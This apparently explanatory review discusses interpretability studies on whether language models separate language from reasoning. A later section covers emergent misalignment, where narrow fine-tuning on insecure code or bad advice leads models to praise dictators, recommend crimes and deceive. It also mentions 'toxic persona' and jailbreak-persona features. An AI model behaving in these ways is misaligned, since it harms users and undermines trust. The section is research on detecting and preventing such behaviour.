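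The comparison with physics holds for prediction only if the rival circuits also agree on sentences that weren't used to find them. For example, a circuit that copies the first name and a circuit that rejects the repeated name give the same answers when the recipient comes first, but different answers when the recipient comes second.

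## Language and reasoning in large language models

Even if a language model has many circuits for one task, different kinds of task may still rely on different parts of the model. Findings from neuroscience suggest comparing language with reasoning. Certain areas of the human brain, mostly in the left hemisphere, respond strongly to sentences and weakly to lists of non-words. People with damage confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people think. Many neuroscientists conclude that the brain has a language network separate from its systems for reasoning. Others think this conclusion relies too heavily on brain imaging, or question whether language and reasoning can be separated at all.

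Kyle Mahowald and colleagues applied a similar division to language models in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar, word endings and word meanings. Functional competence means using language to achieve things, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They identify formal competence with the computations that the human brain's language network performs. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether language models contain a matching division.

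### Units that respond to sentences

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the procedure that neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the size of every activation in the residual stream after each layer. For each of these units they computed

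t = (average for sentences − average for non-words) / standard error of the difference

The 1% of units with the highest values became the model's "language network". In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, that is about 1,310 of 131,072 units.

They then set these language units to zero in ten models. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but after the ablation it repeated the word "fool". Zeroing a random 1% of units left the usual continuation intact. On three benchmarks, zeroing only 0.125% of units lowered performance noticeably when they were language units, but very little when they were chosen at random. Performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and classifying its sentiment than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences.

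All three benchmarks test language, so these results don't show whether the same ablation would leave arithmetic intact. A model that can only repeat "fool" may have lost all its other abilities too.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest that setting the units identified as a language network to zero could produce gibberish whatever their role. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that looks for differences in activation is prone to select these outliers, and models depend on them so heavily that even storing their values imprecisely can ruin performance. The random baseline does little to rule this out. If a model had ten such outliers, a random 1% of its units would include none of them about 90% of the time.

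The objection is plausible but incomplete. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 20, so the t-statistic stays the same. An outlier gets a high score only if its activations also differ reliably between sentences and non-words.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ran a relevant control. They used a similar method to find units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. When they split the examples of one phenomenon in half, the sets of units selected from the two halves overlapped by 63% to 95%. When they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. So the method does not pick the same outliers regardless of the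 input. But random labels remove every real difference between the two groups, and an outlier might respond to a real difference for reasons unrelated to language. Random units with equally large activations would be a better baseline for the ablations.

The method has worked poorly for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialised for demanding reasoning, by contrasting hard and easy problems, and for units specialised for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. They found evidence of reasoning units in only three models and of theory-of-mind units in only four.

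In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find theory-of-mind units, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the selected units did no more damage than ablating random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did significantly more damage than ablating the most responsive. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating units selected with arithmetic problems did more damage than ablating units selected with the stories.

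The choice of contrast can also change the result greatly. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses localisation and ablation to argue that theory of mind is integrated with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means). Its estimate of one predicted effect is 0.59 with one set of stimuli and 0.19 with another. A unit's response to a kind of input is therefore weak evidence about what the unit does in the model.

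### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for five formal and five functional tasks. The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, matching pronouns to gender, using words such as "ever" only where grammar permits, naming the category a word belongs to, and forming plurals of invented words. The functional tasks were identifying indirect objects, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming capital cities.

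They studied five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit, the smallest set of connections with a faithfulness of at least 85%, using an improved form of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They then compared every pair of circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's performance another task's circuit can recover.

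| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The formal tasks share little more of their circuits with one another than with the functional tasks. If models had a single language network, the formal tasks should share most of their circuits. The high overlaps are between very similar tasks, with 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, and an average of 0.27 among the three tasks about people, boxes and colours. Grouping the tasks by overlap did not separate formal from functional ones.

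One possible reason is that the functional tasks are also written in English, so their circuits might contain the language network. Hanna and colleagues tested this in one model using symbolic arithmetic and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens, neither of which involves language. The circuits for these two tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average.

The circuits may also overlap because every task needs some of the same machinery. All the circuits included every perceptron layer, and the connections they all shared mostly ran between perceptron layers. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone" and consider it the main source of overlap. But removing it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so it seems to explain little of the typical overlap.

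### Overlap or cross-task faithfulness

The formal tasks do form a separate group when compared by cross-task faithfulness. The separation became clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons instead of connections.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every part equally, which is also why overlap and faithfulness disagreed in the toy network. If the circuits for subject-verb agreement and invented plurals share only a few connections, but those connections carry the information about singular and plural, the agreement circuit may do well on invented plurals. If the shared connections are part of the backbone, the agreement circuit may fail completely on invented plurals.

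The overlap between two circuits also depends on their sizes. On average, the agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections and the colour circuit contained 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, the overlap would be only about 0.24.

Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure because a circuit scores well by capturing the connections that matter most, but they point out that a circuit can also score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer. And a circuit that can do a task in isolation may not be the one the intact model uses. In any case, a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of performance on another formal task, far less than we would expect if the tasks shared a language module.

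The similarity among formal tasks could also come from something narrower than a language network. Subject-verb agreement and invented plurals both depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so a circuit that carries this information could help with both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results favour this reading. Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their selected units, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. In several other categories of grammar, such as quantifiers, even phenomena within the same category shared hardly any units. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

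### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report a much clearer division. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and each of these four domains is matched to a network in the human brain. They acknowledge that researchers have not directly tested many of these tasks in people, so some of the matches are hypotheses.

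Each task consisted of pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score the hidden neurons in every perceptron layer at the last token before the answer, and selected the top 0.1% for each task. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

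They also tested whether the neurons selected for one task affect performance on another. For example, they could run a model on a Python problem but set the neurons selected for addition to the values those neurons would take on a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

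| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall from own domain's neurons | Fall from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a strong double dissociation, so a single shared resource cannot explain the results. But formal reasoning strongly influences the overall averages, because it supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce the average fall from 25.9 points to 19.1.

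The effect of ablation also depends on the method used. Han and colleagues' main method feeds the model misleading information. When they instead set the neurons to their average values in one 32-billion-parameter model, ablation within a domain lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, and less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. Ablation across domains still lowered accuracy less. These results suggest that the selected neurons carry information about the answer, but that the model can often answer correctly without them.

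### How separate the domains are

Two random sets of 0.1% of a model's neurons would overlap by about 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times the overlap expected by chance. Tasks within a domain also use mostly different neurons. Their 12.9% overlap means that each task shares about 23% of its selected neurons with the other, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains.

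The picture also depends on how many neurons count as belonging to a task:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues argue that the ratio falls mainly because specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons, and add that large sets drawn from a limited pool must overlap more anyway. The second effect is small here. Subtracting the chance overlap from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5, so most of the decline must come from neurons of moderate importance that serve several domains.

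Ablation shows the same gradient. In the 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within its domain and 16.6 points outside it. A small group of specialised neurons combined with much shared processing would fit these results better than four modules that work separately. Han and colleagues did not test whether the top 0.1% of neurons are enough to perform a task, so we don't know how much of the mechanism they contain.

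### Shared vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain also have other things in common, such as vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. If neurons respond to these words, the tasks could form the same groups even in a model with no specialised systems for reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups according to the similarity of their prompts. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the four domains and about 0 for a chance match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored highest, at 0.39, with sentence embeddings, in which a separate model represents the meaning of a whole sentence. It scored 0.36 with word embeddings and 0.12 with a simple measure of shared words.

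Han and colleagues also used regression to test whether belonging to the same domain predicts neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity. The coefficient for domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of them, but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which best capture the meaning of whole prompts. A better measure might lower the coefficient further. But sentence embeddings may also capture the fact that two prompts both require physical reasoning, in which case controlling for them removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

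These controls make shared vocabulary unlikely as the whole explanation. Shared vocabulary also does not easily explain the arithmetic results, where Han and colleagues report that problems written in symbols ("132 − 129 =") and in words use the same neurons.

### Templates and answer formats

The controls are less effective against another rival explanation, because they compare only the prompts, and the answers also differ by domain. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, as do many of the code tasks, while most of the language tasks require a choice between two forms of a word. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where we should expect many neurons to help produce a particular kind of answer. A neuron that makes the model more likely to output a number would look like a formal reasoning neuron even if it did no reasoning.

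Another problem is that seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two labelled worked examples and then a new case to label. The model may solve all seven by deciding which example the new case resembles and copying its label, a method that is not specific to physics. This step could explain the overlap because it would differ between the two versions of a problem. The template's wording cannot explain the overlap directly, because it is identical in both versions and attribution patching ignores what they share.

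Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples. If the template affects the overlap, these three should share more neurons with the seven physical tasks than the other social tasks do. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7%, but that average doesn't show which tasks are responsible. Han and colleagues could answer this from their existing results.

Some of the tasks also isolate how the model handles the question, rather than the reasoning they are meant to test. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions differ only in whether the question asks which statement is right or which is wrong. The premises are the same, so the model can make the same deductions in both. The other two physical tasks make a similar change, such as asking which object is harder to stack instead of which is easier. Attribution patching will tend to select neurons that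 respond to this change. If the neurons selected for logic and physics overlapped, that would favour a shared mechanism for handling the question over a separate system for each domain.

The language domain has a similar problem, because five of its eight tasks test agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement tasks share units in a way that most other grammatical tasks do not. Han and colleagues' language neurons may therefore form a mechanism for agreement, which is only part of what the model needs for language.

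### Difficulty and the GPT-2 comparison

Differences in difficulty are a weaker rival explanation. Average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain, and Han and colleagues used only problems that the model answered correctly in both versions. But tasks with equal accuracy can still require different amounts of processing. Choosing between "this dish" and "these dishes" probably takes fewer steps than working out what a loop will print. This might help explain why language neurons are also present in the early layers and the others are not, but it would not explain why physical and social reasoning differ from each other. Testing harder grammar tasks and easier reasoning tasks would show whether the language neurons respond to grammar or to easy tasks.

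Han and colleagues' main evidence that the tasks themselves don't create the groups comes from GPT-2 small. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time in language, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains, well below the 25% expected by chance, because it tended to give the same answer to both. The overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them. Without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57, and the difference was barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on a model being able to do the tasks, and describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. That description seems too strong, since the effect was 0.37 on their own standardised measure, against at least 0.68 in the large models.

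The comparison rules out that these prompts would produce four groups in any network. It is much less useful for choosing between domain-specific reasoning and shared formats, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions isn't following the template or selecting the right kind of answer either. Both explanations therefore predict weak groups in such a model.

Besides being less capable than the other models, GPT-2 has at most about a two-hundredth of their parameters, different training data, and no training to follow instructions. The top 0.1% of the 36,864 hidden neurons in its perceptron layers is only 37 neurons per task, compared with 1,311 or more in the large models, so overlaps between GPT-2's sets are noisy.

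### Social reasoning

The case for a separate social system is the weakest of the four. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points in other domains. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points. Neither comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146), although the neurons for different social tasks overlapped significantly more with each other than with those for other domains.

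With only nine social tasks, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference was significant in both directions when Han and colleagues replaced the neurons with averages or zeros, but scores on other social tasks then fell by less than two points. The results fit a weakly specialised group of neurons. They also fit several smaller groups, because the social tasks range from recognising emotions to judging whether an action is moral. Together with the failures of Jamaa and colleagues' method, these results give little reason to be confident that language models have a counterpart to the brain's theory-of-mind network.

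### Whether interference causes modularity

Even if the four domains were fully separate, we would still need to explain why training separated them. Han and colleagues propose that the cause is interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can require logic, an understanding of motives and some physics at the same time, and these computations might corrupt one another if they shared neurons. During training, an update that improves arithmetic might also damage social reasoning. Separate neurons would reduce both risks.

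Their results are relevant to one rival explanation, suggested by some neuroscientists, that brains specialise to save energy because activity in fewer neurons uses less of it. Training does not reward a language model for keeping neurons inactive, so if such a model specialises anyway, saving energy is not necessary for specialisation.

Han and colleagues did not vary the amount of interference, so their finding does not show that interference causes specialisation. The finding is about equally probable under any account in which training produces specialisation without an energy cost. Neurons may specialise because most documents are about one kind of thing, whether or not different computations would interfere. Weight decay might favour small groups of neurons, as Merrill and colleagues argued for their much smaller networks. The activation function can also encourage separate units, as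 Driscoll and colleagues found when they compared softplus with tanh.

The interference explanation makes some more specific predictions. Computations can corrupt each other during processing only if they run at the same time, so those that seldom do could share neurons with little interference, as in superposition. Grammar matters in almost every sentence, so it should be separate from everything else, while arithmetic and emotions could share more neurons. As predicted, language has the lowest overlap with other domains, at 1.0%. But the language tasks also look least like the others, so an explanation based on shared formats would predict the same result.

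Researchers could test directly whether interference during processing causes the separation by training small models on the same passages arranged in two ways. One model would see documents that mix arithmetic with stories about people, so it would have to keep track of both, while the other would see them in separate documents. If interference during processing is the cause, the neurons for the two domains should be more separate in the first model. To test for interference during learning, researchers could measure how often an update from one domain raises the loss in another, and check whether domains that conflict more early in training become more separate later.

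### Why the studies disagree

Hanna and colleagues found almost no sign of a language network in their overlaps, while Han and colleagues found a clear one. Overlap among language tasks was similar in the two studies, at 15% and 9.9% respectively. Overlap between language tasks and other tasks differed much more, at 11% for Hanna and colleagues and 1.0% for Han and colleagues.

This is probably due in part to what they counted. A connection between two perceptron layers carries the combined output of thousands of hidden neurons, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same layers would share the connection. Han and colleagues found this arrangement, with neurons for all four domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers. The "neurons" that Hanna and colleagues also analysed were the individual numbers that a component writes to the residual stream, not the hidden neurons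 inside a perceptron layer.

The two studies also stopped adding parts at different points. A circuit with 85% faithfulness has to include nearly everything the task needs, including components that many other tasks use. A set fixed at 0.1% of neurons can leave out most of those components. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to 5%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell to 1.4, which is also the ratio between Hanna and colleagues' 0.15 and 0.11. The exact match may be a coincidence, but we should expect the ratio to fall if the stopping rule matters.

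Model size seems less important, at least within the range Han and colleagues studied. The ratio was 3.5 in their smallest model, 4.8 and 5.9 in the two 32-billion-parameter models, 3.5 and 4.1 in the two with about 70 billion, and 4.3 in the largest. Size could still matter between 8 and 24 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' models, unlike Hanna and colleagues', had also learned to follow instructions.

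The tasks also differed. Hanna and colleagues' functional tasks included no physical or social reasoning, and only one involved comparing numbers. There is no reason to expect tracking boxes and recalling capitals to form a single group, so the low overlap among the functional tasks is weak evidence about whether models have separate systems for particular kinds of reasoning.

In both studies, tasks look more separate when researchers measure what the parts can do than when they count the parts the tasks share. Hanna and colleagues found this using cross-task faithfulness, and Han and colleagues found it using ablation, where the ratio was about 10 instead of 4.

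### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most useful next experiment would vary format and domain independently. Researchers could begin with one sentence, such as "Mei dropped her grandmother's glass vase on the stone floor", and ask either what happened to the vase or how Mei feels. The vocabulary would be almost the same, but one question requires physical reasoning and the other social. They could ask each question directly or after two worked examples, and always have the model answer with the letter A or B. The explanations then make different predictions about which pairs of tasks share neurons:

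| Explanation | Same domain, different story and format | Different domain, same story and format |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific reasoning | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Shared vocabulary | Low overlap | High overlap |
| Shared template or answer format | Low overlap | High overlap |

Changing only the format and keeping the story, or the reverse, would then separate the effect of vocabulary from that of format. Real models may well show both effects, and their sizes would indicate how much each factor contributes.

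Following one large model through training would be a better test than the GPT-2 comparison, because the architecture, tokens and number of neurons would stay the same while the model's abilities changed. Kryvosheieva and colleagues cite work by Duan and colleagues that tracked how syntax units emerge in this way. If the groups reflect reasoning, the neurons for physical tasks should form a group as the model learns to solve physical problems. If they reflect formats, the groups should appear once the model can follow the template, even while it still gets the physics wrong.

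Finally, somebody needs to apply both sets of methods to the same models and tasks. For Han and colleagues' 46 tasks, this would mean finding circuits of connections and sets of hidden neurons, each at a fixed size and at a fixed faithfulness, and measuring overlap, ablation effects and cross-task faithfulness for all of them. The comparison should also include pairs of circuits found from different examples of the same task. Without those pairs, we cannot tell whether an overlap of 0.15 between two formal tasks is low because the tasks use different mechanisms or because the search would return a different circuit even for the same task.

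## Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Training a language model on one subject sometimes changes its behaviour on others, which we might not expect if it handled each subject in a separate part. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread is called emergent misalignment.

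One popular explanation is that models learn to represent malicious characters during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, and that fine-tuning then makes the model act like one. Several groups have found features or directions that fit this explanation, but most rival explanations also predict such a direction.

### The first experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked about other things, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*,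 point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore a better measure of how far the misalignment spreads.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls for the experiment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control is more informative because its code is nearly the same as in the original insecure-code condition, so the spread depends on how the request frames the code as well as on the code itself.

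The effect is real but varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both of two training runs. Smaller models are more susceptible to bad advice than to bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight selected questions were misaligned.

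### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They made misaligned versions of the model by fine-tuning it on insecure code and on incorrect advice about eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. To compare these versions with the original, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

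The researchers first recorded how much each feature's activation rose after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original model with each candidate by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. Ten features stood out for producing misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

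The most effective of the ten features was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. It also responded to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

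Wang and colleagues selected the ten features because steering with them produced misalignment, so that effect is unsurprising. One feature's link to villains and its effect in the fine-tuned models are better evidence, because neither was used to select it.

In each of their models, Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and found that a fifth of these could cause it. They also steered three of the models with random features drawn from those whose activations had shifted most during fine-tuning. At the best steering strength, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for the random ones. A feature's effect therefore depends on what it represents, not just on how much fine-tuning changed it.

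The strongest feature, which represents a harmful jailbreak persona in a Gemma model, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. But in two of the other models, the features that best caused misalignment did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models. As with circuits, a feature that is sufficient to produce a behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses.

### One direction in several models

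Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations over aligned answers. The difference is a direction that points from aligned towards misaligned behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and random directions in a space this large almost always score close to 0. Adding the direction could induce misalignment, and ablating the direction could reduce it. Nadaf also compared how fine-tuning on three kinds of bad advice shifted a model's activations. The shifts scored 0.90 on a measure of how closely their directions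 agreed, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

This is strong evidence that the models had something in common, but weaker evidence that they had only one thing in common, because the difference between two averages is always a single direction, however many changes produced it.

Suppose a model has two unrelated habits, recommending crimes and stating falsehoods, with perpendicular directions. Training on one dataset strengthens both habits by 1, and training on another strengthens them by 1 and 0.6. The differences in average activation are then (1, 1) and (1, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Ablating the (1, 1) direction from the model trained on the second dataset leaves (0.2, −0.2), which removes most of the first habit and slightly reverses the second. The results would look like a single shared mechanism, although the model has two.

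### Four explanations

The explanations differ in what they say about the origin of the spread:

- **A selected character.** Pretraining taught the model to represent many kinds of people. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious person than from a helpful one, so training on it makes the model act more like the malicious person everywhere.
- **An easier general solution.** Training can fit the bad examples with a general change or with one limited to the subject, and the general change is easier to reach.
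- **Weakened safety training.** Fine-tuning damages the training that made the model behave well, and older tendencies return.
- **Several habits.** The examples teach carelessness, sarcasm, deception and so on, and each spreads by itself.

| Explanation | Does it predict one shared direction? | Does it predict that the direction exists before fine-tuning? | Does it predict that reframing the examples prevents the spread? |
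|---|---|---|---|
| Selected character | Yes, if all the datasets suggest the same character | Yes, from pretraining | Yes |
| Easier general solution | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if it makes a narrow solution easier |
| Weakened safety training | Yes, if safety depends mainly on one direction | Yes, from safety training | Not clearly |
| Several habits | No, but similar mixtures can look like one direction | Not necessarily | Not clearly |

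A shared direction therefore counts against the last explanation, though less than it first seems to, and does little to separate the other three.

The behavioural evidence is similarly ambiguous. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models. Deception rose in all eight models, including one whose average shift across the behaviours was small. Deception could be a separate habit, or it could be the behaviour that responds most strongly to a single underlying cause.

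Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence for several mechanisms. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Different datasets activated different combinations of features. For example, a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and these models gave more absurd answers. The features' directions were more alike than random ones but not the same. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen several related characters or tones, with some behaviours depending more on one than on another.

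### Whether the direction exists before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found their feature using an autoencoder trained on pretraining text, and steering with it changed the original GPT-4o's behaviour. GPT-4o must have been able to use this feature before it was fine-tuned to behave badly. This favours the explanation that fine-tuning selects an existing character over any explanation in which fine-tuning builds the representation from nothing. However, an autoencoder trained on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding a representation that fine-tuning created, so it could miss a rival mechanism.

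Nadaf looked for the direction without using misaligned models. He ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, with two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Only the prompt changed, so the difference in activations reflected how it described the speaker. He extracted a four-dimensional subspace of these differences for each of four domains, including code.

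The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.80), so such sharing is not unique to personas. But the shared persona directions were largely different from the shared style directions, with an overlap of 0.18.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. He also added the persona subspace to the original model, which raised misalignment to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. He fixed the subspace before fine-tuning, which avoided the unrestricted searches that can create the effect they are meant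 to find.

These are impressive results from a single model. However, the random subspace probably carried less of the model's activity, so removing it was a milder intervention, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity. The subspace he extracted also came from a model already trained as an assistant, so it could come from safety training, as the weakened-safety explanation would allow, rather than from characters in pretraining text.

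Changing the pretraining text is a better test of where the direction comes from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in how it discussed AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no version of the pretraining data consistently reduced the misalignment. This counts against the idea that the model draws mainly on stories about evil AI. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the model draws on stories about human villains, which would still appear throughout the data.

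Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona explanation is compatible with this result, because a story about a villain need not imply that the assistant is one. But the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing might also matter for reasons unrelated to character.

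### Whether a model can learn only the narrow fault

In later work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give bad advice on the training subject without making it broadly misaligned. They did this by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. If training simply selected a malicious character, the model might have had no convenient way to learn bad medical advice alone.

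*Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that the general solution was more stable than the narrow one, had a lower loss, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This result resembles the efficiency account of grokking, in which training moves towards the more efficient of two solutions. The result explains why the misalignment spreads when nothing prevents it. It is compatible with the persona explanation, since a ready-made character could be what makes the general solution efficient. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations if they found equally efficient general solutions that did not use persona features.

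Nadaf's removal experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that a narrow solution was available to the model. When he removed the persona subspace, the model's score for giving bad advice only in the training domain fell from 0.90 to zero, so it did not fall back on the narrow behaviour. However, Nadaf does not treat this score as independent evidence, because it measures the same kind of misalignment as the main test. Giving reckless advice on one subject may already use part of the representation he removed.

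Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models while fine-tuning them on insecure code, then looked for the last copy of each model with no detectable misalignment. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. They conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and recommend stopping early.

The mechanism behind a behaviour can change before the behaviour does. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers appeared only at higher proportions, between 25% and 75%. The feature may also become more active early in training and affect answers only after it passes some threshold, much as the generalising circuit in clock arithmetic grew long before test accuracy improved. Measuring the feature in Schreiber and Goldstein's saved models would show whether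 this happened. If the feature did not become more active until the misalignment appeared, a separate late process would be more likely.

### Whether safety training has simply worn away

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60), which they consider consistent with erosion. But a high score can drop further than a low one whatever the mechanism, and they acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

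Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, to train two versions of a smaller reasoning model. The version without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. The spread therefore does not require the loss of refusal training, since it also occurred in models that never had any.

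The test does not rule out a broader form of erosion, because these models had still learned to act as helpful assistants. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the activity of features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity and strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm. Losing one character and gaining another may be two descriptions of the same change.

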